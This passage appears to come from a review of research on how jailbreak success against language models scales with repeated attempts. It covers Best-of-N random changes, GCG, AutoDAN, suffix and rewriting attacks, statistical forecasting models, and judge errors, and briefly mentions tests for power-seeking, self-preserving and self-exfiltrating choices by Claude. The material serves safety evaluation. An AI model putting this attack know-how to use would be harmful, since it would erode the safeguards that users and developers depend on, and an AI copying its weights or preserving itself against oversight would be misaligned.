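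In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), an overlapping group of researchers then found faults with both methods. They point out that fitting a line treats the success rates at different N as separate observations with equally large errors, even though the rates come from the same attempts and their errors differ in size. The line may also fit a part of the curve that has not yet settled into its final slope.

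The line-fitting method they tested sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. As they write it, the method makes log(ASR) itself a straight line in log N. The formula from Hughes and colleagues can never exceed 100%, so this criticism does not apply to it.

Kazdan and colleagues argue that the binned method gives too much weight to very small values of p and so underestimates success at large N. They proposed fitting a Beta-binomial distribution to the success counts instead. In one simulation with 64 requests and four attempts at each, the new method's typical error in predicting ASR@1,000 was about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 17 for the binned method. This was an easy case, because the true rate was about 99.9% and the simulated values of p came from a Beta distribution. But the new method's predictions were also the closest to the measured rates on the jailbreak data from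 Hughes and colleagues.

### The method step by step

Feng and colleagues use the same fit in their method, SABER (scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk), and add a simple formula for extrapolating. They first make n attempts at each request and count the successes, k.

They then assume that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1).

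The mean of the Beta distribution is α / (α + β). The parameter α controls how many requests have p close to 0, and β does the same for p close to 1. If both are below 1, the distribution is U-shaped, with most requests either very hard or very easy.

The fit uses the success counts. If p comes from a Beta distribution and attempts are independent, the probability of k successes in n attempts is

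C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β).

This is the Beta-binomial distribution. C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k successes among n attempts, and B is the Beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fitting the model means finding the α and β that make the observed counts for all requests most probable.

The Beta distribution improves most on k/n as an estimate of p for requests with no successes. Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, a request that has failed 100 times has an expected p of 0.4/104.4, or about 0.004, and a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 900 attempts. This estimate draws on results from the other requests, because a list with many values of p around 0.01 or 0.02 probably has some just below that too.

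Averaging (1 − p)^N over the Beta distribution gives the expected survival rate. For large N it is approximately

c × N^(−α),

where c is a constant that depends on α and β. This is the power law of Schaeffer and colleagues, with α as the exponent.

One could calculate the survival rate directly from the fitted α and β, but Feng and colleagues usually got better results by starting from the survival rate they had already measured after n attempts:

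survival at N = survival at n × (n/N)^α.

They call this the anchored formula. If 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted survival rate after 1,000 is 0.2 × 0.1^0.4, or about 0.08, for an ASR of 92%. The constant c drops out, so the prediction depends less on how well the Beta distribution describes the easy requests.

### Predictions for a thousand attempts

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks: the random text changes used by Hughes and colleagues, a model trained to write suffixes (ADV-LLM), and a model trained to rewrite prompts (Jailbreak-R1). The targets were Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini. The judges were HarmBench's classifier and GPT-4.1 mini, so GPT-4.1 mini judged its own answers in some tests.

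For each of the twelve combinations, they made 10,000 attempts at every request to get an accurate ASR@1,000. They then drew 100 of the attempts per request at random and predicted ASR@1,000 from those alone. The table gives averages over five such draws.

| Attack | Target | Judge | Measured | Naive | SABER | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes | GPT-4.1 mini | HarmBench | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% | 0.16 |
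| Suffixes | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.2% | 58.9% | 70.0% | 0.15 |
| Suffixes | Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.44 |
| Suffixes | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 mini | 99.3% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 1.01 |
| Random changes | GPT-4.1 mini | HarmBench | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% | 0.37 |
| Random changes | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% | 0.31 |
| Random changes | Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% | 0.81 |
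| Random changes | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 mini | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% | 0.54 |
| Rewriting | GPT-4.1 mini | HarmBench | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% | 0.99 |
| Rewriting | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 98.4% | 90.3% | 97.9% | 0.72 |
| Rewriting | Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% | 0.64 |
| Rewriting | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 mini | 92.7% | 73.3% | 90.6% | 0.51 |

SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive estimate. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the twelve errors in its table average 1.66.) In three of the combinations, at least 97% of requests had already succeeded after 100 attempts, so there was almost nothing left to predict. Over the other nine, the average error was 2.1 points for SABER and 15.6 for the naive estimate.

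The naive estimate is a weak baseline. It treats k/n as the true p, so it predicts that a request with one success in 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed within 1,000, and that a request with none never will. Its predicted success rate for 1,000 attempts is therefore almost the same as the observed rate after 100. Fitting a curve to the first 100 attempts, as Hughes and colleagues did with 1,000, is a fairer comparison. Feng and colleagues tested a version of that method in two settings, and the anchored formula beat it in both.

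The two largest errors, 6.05 and 3.18 points, were both for random changes against GPT-4.1 mini. SABER's estimates were too low in nine combinations and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the tendency to underestimate but do not explain it.

Errors in percentage points also look small when ASR is close to 100%. For rewriting against Llama under the HarmBench classifier, SABER predicted that 3.6% of requests would survive, and 1.3% did. The error is 2.3 points of ASR, but the predicted number of surviving requests is almost three times the actual number. The survival rate is therefore more useful for judging how many requests a model will still refuse after a long attack.

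Predictions from fewer attempts were somewhat less accurate. In a separate comparison, SABER's average error for ASR@1,000 was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request and 1.3 points with 200, compared with 14.1 and 5.5 points for the naive estimate. In the most striking case, rewriting against GPT-4.1 mini, ten attempts per request gave a predicted ASR@50 of 93.05%, and the measured value was 93.30%. Some of that precision was luck, since twenty attempts gave a slightly worse prediction of 92.37%.

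The researchers also fitted the model to only some of the requests and used it to predict the rate for the whole list. The average error rose from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. This is the closest the study comes to a test on unseen requests, and the result is encouraging for predicting averages. The result does not help predict which requests will succeed, because the model uses no information about a request except its success count.

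### Attacks that change places as N grows

Against GPT-4.1 mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, the suffix attack had a higher ASR@1 than random changes. By 15 attempts, random changes had the higher success rate, and after 1,000 attempts they reached 93%, compared with 75% for the suffix attack.

The reversal follows from the shapes of the fitted distributions. For the suffix attack, α is 0.16 and β is 0.44, so the distribution is U-shaped, and the attack works almost every time on some requests and hardly ever on others. The mean p is about 27%, but about 26% of requests have p below 0.001. For random changes, α is 0.37 and β is 2.14. The mean is lower, at about 15%, but only 11% of requests have p below 0.001, so further attempts keep succeeding on requests where earlier ones failed.

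A larger α therefore means faster growth. Of the requests still unbroken after 100 attempts, about 69% remain unbroken after 1,000 if α is 0.16, but only about 15% do if α is 0.81. One sentence in the paper mistakenly associates a small α with rapid growth, which contradicts the paper's formula.

Researchers who compare attacks or models by ASR@1 alone can thus rank them wrongly for an attacker who makes many attempts. They can get some warning of this by also fitting α, which takes a small fraction of the work of running 1,000 attempts.

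### When the Beta distribution does not fit

The Beta distribution is mainly a convenient choice. Feng and colleagues checked it with two statistical tests on each of the twelve combinations. Nine passed, one was marginal and two failed. The marginal and failing cases included lists with too many requests near p = 0 or p = 1. Passing only moderately supports using the Beta distribution, because the extrapolation depends mostly on very hard requests, and a list of 159 requests contains few of them.

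In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a variant of the model to three defended targets. It underestimated the success rates after 100 attempts, predicting 55%, 19% and 9% when the measured rates were 67%, 22% and 15%. They attribute the errors to the assumed distribution, because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely. Their variant used a different fitting method and did not start from the measured rate, so the errors are stronger evidence against the Beta assumption than against the anchored formula.

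The Beta distribution also doesn't allow for requests that can never succeed. It gives every request some chance of success, so ASR must eventually reach 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of requests has p = 0, and ASR then levels off below 100%. In the earlier example, 20% of requests were unbroken after 100 attempts. If half of these were impossible and the other half followed the same power law, 14% of requests would still be unbroken after 1,000 attempts, not 8%.

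Kazdan and colleagues simulated a list in which half the requests had a success probability of p = 0.3 and the other half had p = 0. The Beta-binomial fit overestimated the success rate when there were too few attempts at the impossible half.

The method fails if no request succeeds. The best fit then sets every p to zero, so the predicted ASR is 0% for any N. This matters for the most resistant current models, which Feng and colleagues did not test.

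The anchored formula also assumes that α stays the same as N grows, but Biroli found that success over larger numbers of attempts does not follow a fixed power law. The paper's confidence intervals allow for uncertainty in α but treat both the power law and the measured starting rate as exact.

As Kazdan and colleagues point out, the assumption of a fixed p also rules out attacks that adapt to earlier answers.

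### What the fitted numbers describe

The fitted values do not support using α as a measure of the strength of a model's safety training. On GPT-4.1 mini they range from 0.15 to 0.99, depending on the attack and the judge, and on Llama they range from 0.51 to 1.44. The suffix attack has the lowest values on GPT-4.1 mini and the highest on Llama, probably because its developers trained it on Llama 3 8B, which is closely related to the Llama target.

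The choice of judge also affects α, which is higher under the HarmBench classifier than under GPT-4.1 mini in all six pairs that differ only in the judge. The classifier could be producing more false positives. These accumulate over attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues calculated, and make the hardest requests look easier than they are. The two judges may also apply different criteria for success. Distinguishing between these explanations would require human labels for these answers.

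A tester who changes the attack, the target, the judge or the list of requests therefore has to collect new data and fit the model again. SABER extrapolates well to more attempts and predicts averages for further requests from the same source reasonably well. Feng and colleagues did not try to predict results for a new attack or target, and the method offers no way to do so.

SABER also has no terms for helpfulness pressure, prompt confusion or safety training, so it cannot explain why its estimate of α is 0.37 for one combination and 0.81 for another. One could let these factors shift the mean of the Beta distribution, much as they shift the logit in the three-factor regression, and fit the combined model to success counts from several attacks and targets. Features of the requests would also be worth including, because the difficulty rankings of requests correlate strongly between models.

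## The dispute over the shape of the curve at large numbers of attempts

Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law with a fixed exponent to 10,000 attempts, and SABER's Beta distribution also leads to a power law with a fixed exponent at large N. Two papers from 2026 dispute this shape, using models from statistical physics. One adds an exponential term that dominates under strong attacks, and the other replaces the fixed exponent with one that keeps growing.

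The curve's shape affects predictions of how long a model's refusals will hold. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a paper on repeated sampling, compares the curves by how many attempts it takes to halve the survival rate. On an exponential curve, each halving takes the same number of additional attempts, about 69 if each attempt has a 1% chance of success. On a power law with exponent b, each halving multiplies the total number of attempts by 2^(1/b). If b is 0.4, the next halving after 1,000 attempts takes about 4,700 more.

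### A minimum chance of success

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, follow Schaeffer and colleagues in focusing on the safest requests, which determine the survival rate at large N. The Beta distribution lets p come arbitrarily close to 0, but Halder and colleagues allow for the possibility that p has a lower bound above 0.

They write the highest chance of a safe answer that any request can have as e^(−μ). The lowest possible p is then 1 − e^(−μ), which is close to μ when μ is small. They also assume that the share of requests within a small fraction ε of this maximum is c × ε^ν, where a small ν means that many requests crowd near it. For large N, they prove that

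survival ≈ c × Γ(ν + 1) × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN),

where Γ is the gamma function and only contributes a constant. The reasoning is short. Each request's chance of a safe answer is e^(−μ) times some number between 0 and 1. Over N attempts the first factor becomes e^(−μN), and averaging the N-th powers of the second gives a power law, as before. If μ is 0, only the power law remains, and the Beta distribution is an example of that case.

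With ν = 0.4 and μ = 0.001, going from 10 attempts to 100 multiplies the survival rate by 0.36, close to the 0.40 of a pure power law. Going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by 0.16, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 by about 0.00005. A tester who stopped at 100 attempts would hardly notice the exponential term and would badly overestimate how many requests survive 10,000 attempts.

### Answers as arrangements in a spin glass

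Halder and colleagues built a toy model of text generation to explain why p might have a minimum. They based it on spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms pull on one another in conflicting directions, so no arrangement satisfies all the pulls and a great many are almost equally stable. In the model, an answer is a string of two-valued symbols, and the prompt sets random strengths for the pulls between the symbols. Strings with little conflict are the most likely, and they form clusters of similar strings.

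An undisturbed copy of the model defines safety. Its clusters are ranked by a rule that favours the more probable ones, and the first few count as unsafe. In a second copy, which represents the model under attack, the attacker's added text acts like a magnetic field that makes strings near the unsafe clusters more likely. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* equates a weak field with short additions to the prompt and a strong field with long ones. Under a weak field, some prompts remain almost perfectly safe, so p can still approach 0 and the survival rate follows a power law. A strong field gives every prompt some chance of an unsafe answer, which makes μ positive.

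The toy model shows that a single mechanism can produce both curves, but the values of μ and ν for a real model still have to come from measured success rates.

### Tests with and without an optimised prompt

Halder and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from instruction-tuned Llama and OLMo models and used Mistral-7B to judge them. They sent requests without an attack or with text optimised by GCG or AutoDAN. Without an attack, the curves were roughly straight on the logarithmic axes that Hughes and colleagues also used, but with optimised text they bent downwards, as the exponential term predicts. The researchers describe the results as qualitatively consistent across models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and across AdvBench and HarmBench requests.

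The exception is a stronger target, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5. Its curve stayed approximately straight even under attack, while the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct bent sharply. They conclude that the form of the law depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

The bend is real in Halder and colleagues' data, but the evidence for the theory behind it is weaker. The longer formula contains the power law as a special case, so it can never fit worse. They present fits to measured curves but do not forecast results left out of the fit.

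### A fixed barrier and a variable one

Biroli also borrows from the physics of glasses, but begins with the single attempt. The attack is Best-of-N, with a fresh random change to the request each time. In this picture, the model starts in a safe region and a jailbreak is an escape over a barrier into an unsafe one. Physicists use Arrhenius's law for such escapes, in which the chance of crossing falls exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the temperature. Biroli's formula, with different letters, is

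p = e^(−A − V/T),

capped at 1. T is the sampling temperature. A is a fixed barrier that belongs to the request, and neither the temperature nor the random change affects it. V is a variable barrier that each random change draws afresh from an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The average height of V for a given request is v.

The highest success probability that any random change can reach is therefore e^(−A). Averaged over all random changes, the per-attempt probability is

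e^(−A) / (1 + v/T).

Biroli calls the negative logarithm of this average the effective barrier, E, so a request's per-attempt probability is e^(−E).

For a typical request to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at T = 1, the fitted values are about A = 2.14 and v = 8.1. No random change gives more than a 12% chance of success. The median change gives a 0.04% chance, but about 6% of changes have a V below 0.5 and give a chance between 7% and 12%. The average chance is 1.3%, and most of it comes from a minority of the changes.

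The model's five parameters are the averages and spreads of A and log v across requests, and the correlation between the two. Biroli assumes that both quantities are normally distributed across requests.

### Why the exponent drifts

If A and log v are normally distributed, E is approximately normal too. The survival rate after N attempts is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N, or equivalently with E above log N. Each tenfold increase in attempts raises this threshold by 2.3. Because E is approximately normal, each such increase in the upper tail removes a larger fraction of the surviving requests than the one before.

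Suppose E has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The share of requests above the threshold is 76% at 100 attempts, 32% at 1,000, 5.4% at 10,000 and 0.3% at 100,000. These tenfold increases in attempts multiply the share by 0.43, 0.17 and 0.05, whereas a power law would multiply it by the same number each time. In Biroli's formula, the local exponent eventually grows in proportion to log N, and more slowly when the requests differ more.

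This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' result that a fixed exponent b requires a density of p proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, adds a second case. If the density near zero is below a multiple of e^(−c/p^a), for some positive a and c, the survival rate falls faster than any power of N. Biroli's distribution lies between these cases because its density vanishes faster than any power of p but not as fast as e^(−c/p^a). The resulting curve is steeper than any power law but less steep than an exponential.

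### Forecasts for ten thousand attempts

Biroli tested the quantitative model on five open-weight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The two main targets, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received 400 AdvBench requests each, and the others received 100. The random changes were mostly noise added to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word fragment inside the language model. Adding this noise requires access to the language model's weights.

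For the fit, Biroli made 100 random changes to each request and drew 300 answers to each changed prompt. The test used a separate run with 10,000 random changes per request and one answer to each changed prompt. Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier, was the main judge. Biroli repeated the analysis with HarmBench's classifier and with labels that required both judges to agree.

The table gives the average error in the base-10 logarithm of the survival rate, for numbers of attempts between 100 and 10,000.

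| Target | Judge | Biroli | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Granite | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Both agree | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Granite | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both agree | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors of 0.09, 0.22 and 0.29 mean that the predicted share of unbroken requests is wrong by factors of about 1.2, 1.7 and 1.9, respectively. Biroli's curve was the most accurate in all six comparisons, and none of its parameters were adjusted to the test run.

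However, the fit used 30,000 answers per request to predict a run of 10,000. It is a good test of the curve's shape, but it does not reduce the number of answers needed. With that many answers, the observed success frequencies alone might have given a good forecast, and Biroli does not include this naive baseline. The comparison also covers only the fitted Beta distribution, whereas SABER usually did better when it started from the measured survival rate.

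The forecasts also worked for requests left out of the fit. Biroli fitted the model to a random half of the 400 requests and predicted the survival rate of the other half, repeating this 20 times. Under the two stricter sets of labels, the average errors were 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta distribution. With Qwen2.5-3B and the Granite judge, the error was 0.46, because one or two requests determined the end of each half's curve. On 200 HarmBench requests, also with the Granite judge, the error was 0.11, compared with 0.19 for the Beta distribution and 0.78 for a power law.

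The drift is clearest on Qwen2.5-7B. With HarmBench's labels, the local exponent was 0.13 at 30 attempts, 0.24 at 100, 0.37 at 300, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. Biroli's curve, fitted to the first hundred attempts, gives 0.13, 0.23, 0.34, 0.48 and 0.63 at the same points. The formula of Hughes and colleagues, fitted to the same attempts, gives an exponent that never goes above 0.28. With a Beta distribution, the exponent would also rise at first but then level off, and there is no sign of that in these figures.

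The older results for closed models are less decisive. In the data from Hughes and colleagues, the survival rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1,000 attempts was 63% of its value at 100, and at 10,000 attempts it was 59% of its value at 1,000. The corresponding figures for Gemini 1.5 Flash are 72% and 63%. The decline sped up for five of the six models but slowed for Claude 3 Opus, whose figures are 44% and 49%. Part of the acceleration follows from Hughes and colleagues' formula, which is a power law in −log(ASR) and not in the survival rate.

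### Predicting another temperature

Since A does not depend on temperature and V/T does, data from one temperature are enough to predict the success rate at any other. If p is known at T = 1, Biroli's formula gives

p at T = e^(−A(1 − 1/T)) × p^(1/T).

With A = 1.81, the average for Qwen2.5-3B, a probability of 1% at T = 1 becomes 0.06% at T = 0.5 and 2.5% at T = 1.5. If the whole barrier depended on temperature, the predictions would be 0.01% and 4.6%.

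Biroli repeated the experiment at temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, using 100 requests and the same random changes as at T = 1. The formula's errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of the version in which the whole barrier depends on temperature. The fitted averages of A and log v stayed about the same, as the formula requires. The formula therefore predicted results for untested conditions, but it was compared only with a simplified version of itself, on one small language model.

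Other attacks fit the formula less well. Raising the temperature T always lowers V/T, so it should never make a request less likely to succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising it made some requests to Llama 2 less likely to succeed, and that the average success rate per answer barely changed.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) also compares temperatures, using models that have taken on different personas. Under one attack, the differences in success rate between personas were largest at temperature 0 and shrank as the temperature rose, while under AutoDAN they were small at 0 and grew. Success rates were only 0% to 18%, so the paper warns against strong conclusions. Still, the opposite patterns are a reason not to expect one temperature law for all attacks.

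### Safety training as the height of the barriers

The fitted barriers could measure the strength of safety training, which is the factor S in the three-factor regression. The table below converts Biroli's averages into values for a typical request at T = 1.

| Model | Highest p for any random change | Average variable barrier v | Typical p | Standard deviation of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 57% | 0.13 | 49% | 0.32 |
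| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12% | 8.1 | 1.2% | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16% | 2.5 | 4.6% | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63% | 7.2 | 6.4% | 1.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 7% | 0.40 | 4.8% | 0.69 |

The two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models differ only in their later training, and both received the same amount of noise. Instruction tuning cut the typical per-attempt probability by a factor of about 40. The higher fixed barrier accounts for a factor of about 5 and the higher variable barrier for a factor of about 8. Tuning also made the logits much more spread out across requests. Requests within one standard deviation of the average have a p between 35% and 67% for the base model and between 0.2% and 7% for the tuned model. The three-factor formula doesn't allow for this wider spread, because it assumes that safety training lowers every request's logit by the same amount.

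Nearly all of Gemma's protection seems to come from the fixed barrier, so even a lucky random change rarely works. Llama seems to have almost no fixed barrier, so its protection depends on lucky changes being rare.

The typical p in the table is weak evidence of which instruction-tuned model is safer, because Biroli chose the amount of noise separately for each model so that the median success rate would be between 1% and 5%. That makes the shapes of their curves comparable but removes most of the difference in overall resistance. The parameters also depend on the attack as well as the model. On Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the amount of noise moved the average E from 6.8 to about 3, a larger effect than any difference between the tuned models in the table.

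They also depend on how the fit treats requests that never succeed. An earlier version of the paper dropped requests with fewer than three successes. Keeping them raised Llama's average E from 2.05 to 2.75 and changed the correlation between the two barriers from roughly zero to clearly nonzero. Even the comparison between the base and tuned Qwen models measures the effect of all instruction tuning, of which safety training is only one part.

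### One hard request can bend the curve

Biroli's own data contain an exponential bend like the one Halder and colleagues reported. On Qwen2.5-3B with the Granite judge, the local exponent rose gradually to about 2 and then jumped to around 100. Biroli attributes this to the list of requests, not to the model.

With a finite list of P requests, the expected survival rate is an average of P exponential curves, one per request. The hardest request's curve declines most slowly, so it alone determines the rate once the other requests have almost certainly succeeded. The expected survival rate after N attempts is then about (1 − p)^N / P, where p is the hardest request's chance of success per attempt. This is a pure exponential, even if the requests came from a much larger population whose curve never becomes exponential.

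The curve should change shape when the number of attempts, N, reaches about 1/p for the hardest request, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. On Qwen2.5-3B with the Granite judge, this predicts a change at 111 attempts. The fitted bell curve implies nearly the same number, because the hardest of 400 requests should lie about three standard deviations above the average. With HarmBench's labels, the predicted change is at about 20,000 attempts. Biroli made 10,000, and the measured curve did not bend within that range.

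Biroli also drew random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the curve for the whole population until its hardest request began to determine the shape of its own curve, and this change came after more attempts in larger subsets. If the minimum p were a property of the model, the change should come at roughly the same number of attempts once a subset is large enough to include requests near the minimum.

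Errors by the judges also affect the curve's shape. For the 20 hardest requests, Biroli checked 97 answers that Granite had flagged and HarmBench had not, and found only two harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all answers to these requests, so the bend near 111 attempts comes mostly from its errors. False positives from Mistral-7B, the judge in the experiments by Halder and colleagues, could have had the same effect. Human labels for answers to their safest requests would help rule this out.

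### Why the bend appears under stronger attacks

The finite-list explanation also predicts the main finding of Halder and colleagues, that the bend depends on the attack. A strong attack raises the p of the hardest request along with the others, so the bend comes after fewer attempts. Without an attack, or against a more resistant target such as GPT-Turbo-4.5, the bend may come only after more attempts than anyone made.

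The averages and spreads that Biroli fitted for the same 100 requests to Qwen2.5-3B imply a bend at roughly 50,000 attempts under the weakest noise and at about 70 under the noise used in the main experiments. An experimenter who made 1,000 attempts would therefore see the exponential curve only under the stronger noise.

The contrast would remain even with an unlimited number of requests, because the stronger noise also reduced the standard deviation of E from 1.6 to about 0.5, making the requests more alike. Biroli's formula then gives a local exponent of about 2.7 at 100 attempts, compared with 0.2 under the weakest noise. Over a limited range, a curve that steepens this quickly could easily be mistaken for a power law with an exponential correction.

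However, the attacks in the two papers differ. Biroli says that the barrier model does not describe GCG or AutoDAN, because these attacks improve a prompt step by step instead of changing it at random. The finite-list argument assumes only that each request has a fixed p and that attempts are independent, so it doesn't need the barrier model. Those assumptions are reasonable when answers are sampled repeatedly from a finished prompt.

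The two papers are mathematically consistent. Halder and colleagues' theorem holds exactly for any finite list in which every request has some chance of success, with ν = 0 and μ set by the hardest request. The dispute is over whether μ would remain positive for an unlimited supply of requests. Biroli's explanation accounts for the reported pattern with fewer assumptions, but it has not been tested on the data from Halder and colleagues, who do not appear to have published a reply.

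A direct test would run the same strong attack on a much longer list of requests and check whether the bend moves. In Biroli's model, going from 400 requests to 4,000 would increase the number of attempts before the bend by only about 40% if the standard deviation is 0.55. The number would roughly double if the standard deviation is 1.16, the value under HarmBench's labels.

### How much a fixed number of attempts can reveal

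Testing a longer list of requests would not alone settle the question either. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that with n attempts per request, the success counts determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ across the population of requests. These averages fix the survival rate for up to n attempts. But different distributions of p can usually produce the same counts and different survival rates beyond n attempts, however many requests researchers test.

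One of Singh and Singh's examples closely matches this dispute. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the survival rate is 1/(N + 1), which approaches a power law. They construct a second distribution in which p takes only a limited number of values, so the survival rate eventually falls exponentially. With 64 attempts per request, both distributions give exactly the same pattern of success counts. Researchers therefore could not use such data to detect a bend that first appears at several hundred attempts unless they assumed a particular family of curves.

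To see how much this matters in practice, Singh and Singh used public records of 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems. They calculated which failure rates after 1,000 attempts would be compatible with the success counts from fewer attempts, assuming those counts had no sampling error. For Llama-3-8B on one set of mathematics problems, the counts from 16 attempts were compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 0.09% to 17%. With 64 attempts, the range narrowed to 6.6% to 6.8%. However, results from a real list of 128 problems do have sampling error. An exact confidence interval that allowed for this error, but used only the share of problems with no successes in 16 attempts, typically ran from almost zero to 42%.

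Even very long runs leave the success rates of the hardest cases unmeasured. In the programming set, 87 of 140 problems had no successes in 10,000 attempts. In Biroli's experiments, between 39 and 43 of the 400 requests had no successes when both judges had to agree. Under the bell curve, all of these requests have some chance of success, while under a model that includes impossible requests, some of them would have none. This difference would start to matter at about 10,000 attempts, where the forecasts tested so far stop.

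### The judges' errors in human terms

Biroli labelled 500 answers from the long run on Qwen2.5-3B by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and left out 37 unclear ones. When the sample is weighted to represent the whole run, only 14% of the answers Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged and 88% of those both flagged. But of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged, Granite caught 85% and HarmBench only 30%.

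The curve kept a similar form under all three sets of labels, which is good evidence that the drift does not depend on one judge's mistakes. The absolute levels differed greatly, however. The average effective barrier was 3.1 with Granite's labels, 6.5 with HarmBench's and 7.6 when both judges had to agree. These barriers correspond to typical success probabilities of 4.6%, 0.15% and 0.05% per attempt.

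The answers that both judges rated harmless are a larger source of uncertainty. Biroli labelled 96 of them and found three harmful. If the same share held across all 3.8 million such answers in the run, there would be about 119,000 undetected jailbreaks, roughly four times as many as the two judges together detected. The sample is small, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, about 1%, would mean at least 38,000. Nobody knows how these undetected jailbreaks are distributed over the 400 requests. If many of them came from requests that seemed never to succeed, the survival rate as judged by humans would fall considerably faster than any of the fitted curves.

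## Forecasting the worst case among many different queries

SABER and Biroli's barrier model predict the effect of more attempts at the same requests. A developer about to release a model has a different problem, because users will send millions of queries that nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues test 100 to 1,000 queries and use the results to try to forecast how bad the worst of those millions will be.

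The forecasts start from the elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even when every answer in the test is a refusal, because some refused queries are much more likely than others to produce the behaviour if asked again.

Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each of the n queries once.

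### Fitting a line to the highest scores

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Like the logit, this score rises with p and can take any real value.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, then suggests what the highest scores should look like. For a wide range of populations, the maximum of a large sample follows one of only three types of distribution, after suitable rescaling. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel type, whose upper tail is roughly exponential. If S is the share of queries that score above x, then for high x

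log S ≈ a × x + b,

where a is negative. Each tenfold step towards rarer queries therefore adds the same amount to the score. The researchers estimate a and b by least squares from the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a.

They argue for the Gumbel type by analogy. A language model's training loss falls as a power law in computing power, and searching more queries for the highest probability is also a kind of optimisation. However, the theory does not guarantee a straight line at realistic sample sizes. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the normal distribution also has Gumbel maxima, even though its tail is curved on these axes.

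### From a thousand queries to a million

In an invented test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so a tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.41. Extending the line gives the last three rows.

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
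| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

The worst of a million queries should therefore have about a 6.5% chance of eliciting a harmful answer. Adding up the probabilities along the same curve gives about 1.3 expected harmful answers per million queries, so there is roughly a 70% chance of at least one, although no single query works reliably.

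The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test. If the second probability were one in 50,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for a million queries would be 0.55%, about twelve times lower. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine questions about biological agents. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training to generate 100,000 queries for each. They tested these queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it, because they could compute these probabilities exactly without generating any answers.

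They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating actions (such as copying its own weights elsewhere). The queries were 100,000 different system prompts for ordinary business uses, so this part involved no attacker.

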